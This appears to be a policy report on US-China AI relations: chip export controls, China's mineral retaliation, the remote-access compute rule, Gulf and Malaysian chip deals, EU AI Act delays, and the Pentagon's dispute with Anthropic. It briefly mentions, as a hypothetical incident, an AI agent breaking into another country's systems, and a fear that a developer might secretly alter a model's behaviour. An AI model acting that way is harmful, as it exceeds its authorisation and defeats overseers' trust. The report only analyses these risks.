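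China did not make chips that American companies needed, so it retaliated with minerals. Its ban of December 2024 came a day after the Biden administration widened the chip controls, and observers widely saw it as retaliation, according to VOA (2026). Four months later, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons.

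On 9 April 2025, the day Washington raised its tariffs on China to 125 per cent, it also told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The H20 has too little computing power to train large models well, but its memory makes it well suited to running them. As the shortage of rare earths began to threaten factories around the world, American officials looked for more leverage. They restricted chip-design software, then withdrew the restriction, and in July promised Nvidia its H20 licences.

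Rhodium Group distinguishes between foundational controls, which are meant to hold back China's own chip industry, and transactional ones, which are meant for bargaining. Controls on chipmaking machines are foundational, and those on design software turned out to be transactional. The H20 ban is harder to classify. In July 2025 officials claimed for the first time that it had been meant for bargaining from the start. That may be true, since the ban rested on a letter to Nvidia that the government never turned into a formal rule. But the officials had just retreated under pressure and had an obvious motive to present the retreat as planned.

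The truce of October 2025 is a clearer exchange. China suspended several of its mineral controls for a year, and Washington suspended, also for a year, a September rule that extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Rhodium Group had listed the draft of this rule among the measures meant to contain China, so a control that begins as a means of denial can evidently be bargained over later.

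The two summits of 2026 added little on minerals. After the May summit, Financial News (2026) found no specific agreement on rare earths, only a White House statement that China "will address U.S. concerns" about shortages of metals such as yttrium and neodymium. CBS News reported that in September the White House said the two sides were still working to bring rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels". China had apparently not done enough in four months to satisfy Washington, and the May promise included no figure that Washington could hold China to.

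### The rule on rented computing power

The Commerce Department released its rule on remote access on 16 November. The Associated Press reported that it applied immediately, but according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) it took effect on publication three days later, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule treats renting a chip to a Chinese company as a way around the controls, much like shipping the chip to China.

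Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give companies based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold is therefore

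12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100 chips

Training usually relies on 16-bit numbers, which the H100 handles at half that speed. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for the European Union's extra duties for developers. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to serve customers or train a modest model, but not to keep up with frontier developers. It could not easily rent just under the limit from several data centres and combine them for one large training run, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share computing work.

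The rule leaves Washington several ways to soften it. Officials will consider licences case by case, and companies can comment until mid-January. The rule already exempts systems that only recommend products or content to customers, according to the National Law Review (2026). Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the limit before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027. The truce expires five weeks earlier, so officials, whether or not they planned this timing, could still offer generous licensing in return for concessions before many Chinese customers lose access.

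China protested but did not retaliate. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban. The Straits Times pointed out that China could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, without announcing any new restriction.

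The same report gives several possible reasons for this restraint. Xi would like calm relations with Washington until the Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. Beijing was also waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Trump had also just lobbied for the return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned over his ties to a Chinese executive. Huang is one of the strongest American supporters of selling chips to China, and Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Trump's support for him would reassure Beijing. The report found no evidence that China extended the suspension because of Huang, and Wilder thought China had probably planned the extension earlier.

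On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners over excess industrial capacity. China's rate would be 20 per cent, as the truce allows, on top of about 25 per cent from Trump's first term. It would rise to 40 per cent if the truce collapsed, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). The tariffs would not take effect before a hearing on 25 January. The economist Mark Williams said in The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip* that the measures would give Washington "some ammunition" if the trade war resumed. But higher tariffs would also raise American prices, and the cost of living had just contributed to the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections.

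China's new controls on robots came five days later, and the American warning to companies followed within hours. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December.

### Did chips or minerals pay for the AI commitments?

The nuclear statement of November 2024 probably took little effort, because neither government had announced a plan to let AI decide on a nuclear launch and so neither had to change anything. If either side held back on chips or minerals in exchange for the statement, it didn't do so for long. Less than three weeks later, Washington widened its export controls and China banned mineral sales.

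The AI dialogue also seems to reflect a shared interest more than an exchange of concessions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found that the first talks, in May 2024, produced no substantive agreement. More than two years passed without another round, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given the pace of AI development. In May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to resume the dialogue. Its short statement, carried in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), mentioned neither chips nor minerals. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that Washington emphasised deals while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the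 relationship.

In September the two governments described the dialogue and the incident channel in almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both statements. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November 2026" and China's State Council said "in November 2026". Both governments described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither attached a condition to the dialogue or the channel.

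The summit's economic terms were much more specific than its AI terms. According to CBS News, the White House said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the two sides were working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods. The AI terms had no budget, staff or list of incidents. If either government had given up something valuable for a reporting channel, it would probably have wanted to know which incidents the other side had to report.

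An unwritten deal remains possible. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent, who negotiates with China on trade, also focused on the AI channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. He could have linked the two subjects. China may also have thought it could ask for something in return for its cooperation. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage. However, none of these accounts mentions China asking for chips in return.

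The evidence for a trade is weakest in Shenzhen, where the two governments described different commitments. In the Chinese account, reported by Global Times (2026), Xi called for both countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but the account doesn't mention the military promise that Bessent announced. Washington was also tightening its chip controls that week, which would have been a strange thing to do in exchange for a promise. China extended the minerals suspension five days later, but the tariff truce explains the extension better because their dates roughly match.

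On this evidence, all four commitments were easy enough to give freely, though they can still be useful. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, conclude that past dialogues between the two countries lasted when meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides found them useful. Their model is the talks on avoiding military accidents at sea. This approach has limits, since China cancelled those talks in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

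Triolo told VOA that for the incident channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought a likely incident would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, breaking into systems in the other country. Reporting this promptly could prevent a false accusation of attack, but it would also reveal a weakness in one of the reporting country's leading companies, and its government might well want something in return. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that neither government yet has an institution that combines technical expertise, authority over national security and access to its top leaders.

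### Could chips buy limits on AI?

The argument for using chip controls as leverage is that China will find racing less attractive, and limits on both sides more attractive, if it cannot get enough compute to catch up. On this view, Washington should keep its controls until China accepts limits that inspectors can check, because the United States cannot take back chips once they are sold. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave this view some indirect support. According to VOA, he said that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. This may imply that China would be more willing to negotiate if it were further behind, though McGuire did not say so.

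Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that US export controls on AI chips can hold China back for long. Smugglers can make large profits by evading them, and developers can get more from the chips they have by improving their algorithms. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model for much less than its American rivals. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but argues that any single chokepoint will eventually fail.

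Rhodium Group notes that DeepSeek trained its model on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer buy legally, so its success did not show that a developer could do without them. Estimates of China's own chip production are also hard to interpret. In mid-2025 American government sources expected Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 200,000 that year, while others expected 700,000 or more. Nvidia had already shipped more than 3.6 million of its newest chips that year. The higher estimate for Huawei included chips made with parts that it had obtained from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company through two little-known firms. Some of China's apparent substitution for foreign chips was therefore leakage through export controls, which is as much an argument for enforcing the controls better as for abandoning them.

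The long-term problem of substitution is harder to solve, because neither tightening nor loosening the controls reliably stops it. Tight controls leave the Chinese market to Huawei. In 2025 Trump officials tried what Rhodium Group calls a "sliding scale", letting Nvidia sell better chips to China as Chinese chips improved. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. But the sliding scale gives Beijing another reason to support Huawei, since each improvement in Huawei's chips would push Washington to relax its controls further. Chinese buyers also know that Washington could cut them off again. The small number of H200 orders that Bessent reported is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

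In September, Trump refused to slow American AI development because the United States was ahead. That lead may make having no deal better for the country than any deal, but he put it at only one to two years. The United States made a similar choice when it refused to trade away its multiple-warhead missiles, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own a few years later. A country that expects to lose an advantage may get better terms by trading it early, if compliance with the limits can be verified.

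Satisfying both McGuire's concern and Trump's is difficult. If controls widened the American lead enough to make China want limits, they would also make Washington less willing to accept limits. A bargain over development would probably require China to fear falling further behind while Washington feared it was about to lose its lead. Both governments could hold these fears at once if they disagreed about who was gaining, but neither would have much reason to admit its own.

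Smaller limits would not require this combination. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve discussions, but he thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could reduce the risk of accidents without slowing either side much.

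MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange on shared technical dangers, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and would exclude chip export controls from the talks. This would make a dispute over chips less likely to end the talks, but Washington would give up its strongest inducement for China to agree to anything more ambitious. Their advice is sound for the commitments made so far, which needed no inducement, but a cap on training would probably need one.

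### What China says it wants

Public statements from Chinese officials suggest that Beijing sees the chip controls as a breach of the truce. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry listed American actions since the Busan meeting, including sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, proposed investment limits, the remote-access rule and more than 20 measures by the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026), the ministry said the remote-access rule was an attempt to suppress China's AI development. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have little reason to expect that accepting AI limits would get the rule lifted.

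Chinese scholars gave more varied advice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm from its latest measures. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was more optimistic and wanted officials on both sides to carry out what their leaders had already agreed. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued for practical cooperation on AI safety alongside competition. Zhao Minghao, who had described Beijing's "re-escalation switch", said China was trying to keep the AI dispute from affecting the trade truce.

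None of these officials and scholars offered to limit Chinese AI in return for chips. That is weak evidence about what Xi would accept in private, because a government that wants large concessions would not begin by announcing that it is willing to make a deal. Keeping AI and trade separate also suits China for now, because it can keep the benefits of the truce while still claiming that the chip rule is illegitimate.

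### Who in Washington can promise relief?

Disagreements among American officials can undermine any American offer to lift a chip control. In June 2025 Bessent told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". A month later Lutnick suggested that the return of the H20 was a concession for rare-earth magnets. A Chinese negotiator could not have told from these statements whether the United States wanted anything in exchange for the H20.

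Bessent and Lutnick clashed again in November 2026, when Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing and said he understood both sides, the Associated Press reported. If Trump was right about the delay, Washington had been quietly conceding to China by not enforcing its own rules. China could benefit from this but could not rely on it, because no agreement recorded the concession and a scandal was enough to end it. Bessent later played down the disagreement, telling CNBC that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", AsiaOne reported.

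Beijing has so far treated the division partly as a reason for patience. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that different American agencies have "different practices" and that China was giving the United States time to decide what it wanted. The division makes it easier for Beijing to overlook a hostile rule and keep dealing with Trump. But it also makes his promises less valuable, since Chinese officials have seen how quickly an agency can introduce a restriction during a truce.

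Congress could make it harder for Trump to promise China relief from export controls. The House has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced AI chips. If the senators' proposal became law, Trump could no longer guarantee a licence himself. Schelling's argument about tied hands implies that such a law could make an American refusal to sell more believable, but it would also make an American promise to sell less believable.

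A narrow offer would be easier to believe than a general promise of better treatment. The United States could, for example, license a stated amount of rented compute for six months while China issued mineral licences on a matching schedule. Each side could stop if the other did. The exchange could include an AI commitment, but only if the two governments had agreed how to verify it.

The Miami summit seems more likely to deal with trade. Trump's aides had said before his Asian trip that the tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods would not be ready for Shenzhen, and AsiaOne reported that these cuts and the future of the truce would probably be left to the December meeting. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* described the measures announced around the start of December as a test of the truce. If the leaders don't extend the truce, the tariff relief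 and the pause on some of China's rare-earth controls will expire on 10 January, and the suspension of the minerals ban will expire on 27 January.

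## Chip access and tariffs as pressure on third countries

China can answer American chip controls by holding back minerals. Most other countries that want American chips cannot make a comparable threat, so they have to offer something in return. Since 2024 the United States has granted access to chips in exchange for security promises, investment and, in one case, help in a war. It has also used tariffs to press other governments to weaken their rules on technology, including AI.

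### The Gulf deals

G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), wanted Nvidia chips but also used Chinese equipment, and US officials feared that American technology would leak to China through the company. G42 made the first concessions. By early 2024 it had sold its investments in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Chinese hardware. In April, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and the two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The chips were slow to arrive. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Biden administration spent months helping to broker the Microsoft deal and never reached a broader agreement with the UAE, while both companies waited for licences.

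Microsoft took on much of the enforcement. It told Reuters in 2024 that its contract allowed it to impose financial penalties if G42 broke its promises, and to enforce those penalties through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts. But Microsoft was also an investor in G42, which gave it a reason to overlook small breaches. The companies' promises on AI safety were general commitments to responsible development, and they announced no limit on what G42 could train.

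The Trump administration made a much larger bargain in May 2025. It reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced AI chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to stop chips from being diverted. It also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This investment condition brings capital to American companies and helps keep most computing power in the United States, but it does not make a data centre in Abu Dhabi more secure.

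Washington released the chips in batches. The first licences, in October 2025, reportedly covered American companies operating in the UAE but not G42. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of G42's reported annual quota. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, would monitor compliance. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) was still raising the case for publishing those requirements. The department's announcements did not mention testing models or limiting their use. If either company broke the terms, BIS could revoke its licence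 or refuse the next one, but it would have trouble getting back chips already delivered.

The batches lost most of their purpose in July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries. The Emirati government and approved companies can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that American companies operating there, such as Amazon and xAI, no longer need licences either. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) lists the UAE's commitments to protect American technology among the official reasons, but BIS also cited the UAE's support for the war against Iran. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that Emirati forces had carried out dozens of air strikes and that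 Emirati officials lobbied the White House for the new status after the war began.

The UAE probably gained its new status because of the war. Saudi Arabia's Humain had received the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025, on terms the Commerce Department described identically, yet Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that Saudi Arabia does not have that status. Critics point to another possible influence, a January 2025 deal in which investors including Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42, agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Other buyers will find it hard to tell from this case how much a good security record helps.

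Washington kept some leverage over G42 itself. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 lose their approval after 270 days unless they become American companies or successfully reapply, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives the expiry date as 6 April 2027. Bans on particular uses and users apply in the meantime. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American investors. That would give American courts and regulators more power over it, though its data centres would still be in the UAE.

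### One rule for everyone or a deal for each

The Biden administration had tried to avoid separate bargains of this kind. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, countries under an American arms embargo could buy none, and the rest faced limits that rose if they met specified conditions.

In this middle group, which included the UAE, a company could import the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year without a licence. Each country could import 50,000 H100-equivalents in total from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Large cloud companies could exceed the national limits by earning trusted status. An American company with this status had to keep most of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent of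 it in any one middle-group country.

To earn trusted status, companies also had to meet security standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's answers to companies' questions listed requirements on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule also controlled exports of model weights, but only for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers had not published the weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* described the exchange as access for those who accept "safety and security mitigations", but the listed standards were about theft and diversion, so a company could have met all of them while training a dangerous model.

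The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. G42's first approval was for 35,000 GB300 chips, each at least twice as powerful as an H100. That exceeds the 50,000 H100-equivalents that the rule would have allowed the whole UAE over three years without a government agreement.

The Carnegie Endowment accepted that separate deals could be useful because they let Washington ask each country for what it can best provide. For example, it wanted Washington to make the Gulf states stop investing in Chinese AI and chips. But it doubted that the State and Commerce Departments had enough staff to negotiate dozens of such deals, and warned that they might give away important technology for something like extra soybean purchases. It preferred tiers with a clearer route upwards than under the Diffusion Rule, which had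 no stated way for a middle-group country to join the top group.

A published rule also makes American assurances easier to believe. A government that knows how many chips it can get for meeting each standard can judge whether the standard is worth meeting, and can complain if it meets the standard and gets nothing. Under separate deals, it has to guess what Washington will want next. However, a published rule doesn't give much assurance either if the next president can abandon it within four months.

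| Arrangement | Security promises | AI safety promises | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Remove Chinese equipment, protect chips and models | Responsible development, in general terms | Mainly Microsoft | Financial penalties, enforced by arbitration |
| G42 and Humain licences, 2025 | Security and reporting duties, not published | None made public | BIS | BIS can revoke or refuse licences |
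| UAE's new status, 2026 | Prevent diversion | None made public | BIS | BIS can withdraw approval |
| Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Detailed standards for large buyers | None on how models behave | BIS | Loss of trusted status |
| Chips for Peace, proposed in 2024 | Protect model weights | Tests for dangerous abilities, rules on release | International experts and other members | Expulsion and loss of chip supply |

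### Chips for safety rules

The last row of the table is the best-known proposal to make chip supply depend on AI safety. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggested that the United States and its allies form a club whose members would commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of AI with poorer members, and keeping non-members from obtaining dangerous AI.

The members would negotiate common safety standards and write them into their own laws. A likely standard would require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and the agreement would not cover models without such abilities. Experts from a central organisation would check compliance, members would assess each other, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software. Shared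 benefits, such as subsidised access to AI models, would compensate members for the restrictions.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed a similar idea, a ban on chip exports to any state unless an international agency had certified that state's regulation of frontier AI. This would take the decision away from the seller, who might otherwise forgive a breach in return for something unrelated, such as help in a war.

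O'Keefe acknowledged several difficulties. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so cutting off a country would also hurt its hospitals and businesses. A member could collect chips and model weights, then leave with them. Renting out computing power instead would reduce this risk. China might also become an alternative supplier.

A more basic problem is that a chip embargo cannot easily punish the country that controls the chips. The plan needs the United States to regulate its own developers strictly, but O'Keefe conceded that governments might be lenient towards their leading companies or develop frontier AI themselves. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory withhold machines and chips from the United States if it broke the rules, but Taiwan relies on it for defence, and both need the American market. A country asked to limit its AI industry could reasonably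 doubt that the United States would accept the same limits, particularly after Trump's refusal to slow American development. The club could still stop small states from undercutting common rules, but it would not stop a leading state from ignoring them, and most frontier developers are American.

### Malaysia between its supplier and its customers

Malaysia depends on the United States for chips and on China for many of the customers who rent them. Industry insiders estimate that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Washington wants Malaysia to stop chips and computing power from reaching China. But after Malaysia promised in an October 2025 trade agreement to cooperate with American export controls, China's Commerce Ministry expressed serious concern.

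Malaysia at first made limited concessions. In July 2025, after allegations of smuggling, it began to require permits for American AI chips leaving the country, but not for those entering it, and it did not make data centres disclose their customers. Nvidia itself limited its cloud partners to 49 per cent Chinese business. Under that limit, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could have rented out roughly 4,900 to Chinese companies. Under the American rule of November 2026 on remote access, it needs a licence to rent them more than about 750.

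The same rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their supplier sends BIS monthly reports, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Washington is using American ownership as a rough substitute for inspection, as it is with G42. Malaysian companies need these licences even if they obey every rule, unlike their American competitors.

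BIS can add more countries to the five. It also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that it might respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This puts Malaysia's other exports at risk as well as its chip supply.

Malaysia gave way within days. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that anyone who wanted American chips had to accept American rules (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*). The government told data centres to stop serving the companies Washington had blacklisted, and planned a law requiring them to disclose their electricity use and how many restricted chips they import. Malaysia had a lot to lose, since data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first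 nine months of 2026. CIMB Bank estimated that the restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027, assuming six months of disruption and delays to a quarter of construction (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). That is a modest loss for an economy growing at about 5 per cent, but it would fall heavily on a few companies.

Malaysia is willing to comply with US chip curbs but does not yet have the means. On 1 December Johari asked Washington for a list of companies importing Nvidia's chips, telling Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Confidentiality agreements prevent many data centres from naming their customers, and those that only rent out space may not know who uses the computers. Singapore is better prepared. Its prime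 minister, Lawrence Wong, said the government tracks how chips are used in local data centres and offered to help American officials check them (Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*). Pressure on Malaysia will achieve little more until its officials can collect similar information.

### Tariffs against European AI rules

Washington has also used trade pressure to loosen foreign technology rules. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. That August the European Union (EU) and the United States published a joint statement capping American tariffs on most EU goods at 15 per cent. The EU said in the statement that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and would work on security requirements to prevent leakage. Four days later Trump threatened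 countries that kept such taxes and regulations with further tariffs and limits on chip exports.

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to delay the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in machines. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. It moved one set of duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and another from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

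The Commission gave a technical explanation. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following detailed European standards, but the standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline, and many member states had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. The Commission has an obvious interest in denying that it gave in to Trump, so its explanation alone is weak evidence. But the delay in the standards was public, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said in June 2025 that she would not rule out postponing parts of the law if the standards were not ready.

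In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman rejected any pause the next day, while the EU was still negotiating under the threat of much higher American tariffs. The Commission changed its position four months later, after it had secured the tariff ceiling. If fear of tariffs had been the main cause, the Commission would more likely have changed its position during the negotiations.

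The choice of which duties to postpone also fits the domestic explanations better. The EU did not postpone its duties for developers of general-purpose models, most of which fall on American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It also kept the laws on online platforms and digital markets that the US government complained about most. The delay helped many European manufacturers and employers, who would otherwise have had to comply before the standards were finished.

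American pressure probably had some effect. According to a senior EU official cited by the Financial Times in November 2025, Brussels had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. Officials who already favoured a delay could use the risk of a trade dispute as another argument. But the EU got no visible reward. Five days after the Commission published its proposal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers in Brussels that they would have to relax their digital rules further to get relief from steel and aluminium tariffs. In December the US Trade Representative threatened to penalise European service companies and named Mistral among them.

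Late standards and European lobbying would probably have caused a delay even without Trump, though perhaps a shorter or later one. Lutnick's response also gave the EU a reason to resist the next demand, because making a concession Washington wanted had not reduced the pressure.

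## Governments' pressure on AI companies

A government has more ways to pressure a company within its borders than to pressure another government. It can cancel the company's contracts, forbid other firms to deal with the company, or order the company to supply its product. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with all three. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, lost its defence business and went to court.

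### All lawful uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop its limits on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause.

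Anthropic had already allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It then agreed to drop most of its remaining limits but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

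Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company. The formal designations, issued in early March under two procurement laws, were narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter Anthropic received restricted customers only when they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

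The talks continued after Hegseth signed the designation. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they reached no agreement.

### Who decides how the military uses AI

The government argues that elected leaders and their officials must control military operations. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said this authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, argued that a supplier able to withhold or restrict a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

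Michael gave the court two examples. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic placed in the record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The phone call is the stronger example because a commander might not have time to make it. In the other case, Amodei had told the department before the penalties that Anthropic had no objection.

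Anthropic accepted that the Department of War makes military decisions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence but that current AI was too unreliable to control them. He said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on making AI more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out the surveillance Anthropic feared.

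Neither side could easily check on the other. Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual. The company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. If the Pentagon had accepted the limits and then broken them, Anthropic might never have found out. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, but it told the court it feared that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivery.

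### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations separately, because a different court hears cases under each law.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the label | Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Conduct the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by any person |
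| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Label and wider bans unlawful | Label upheld, 2–1 |

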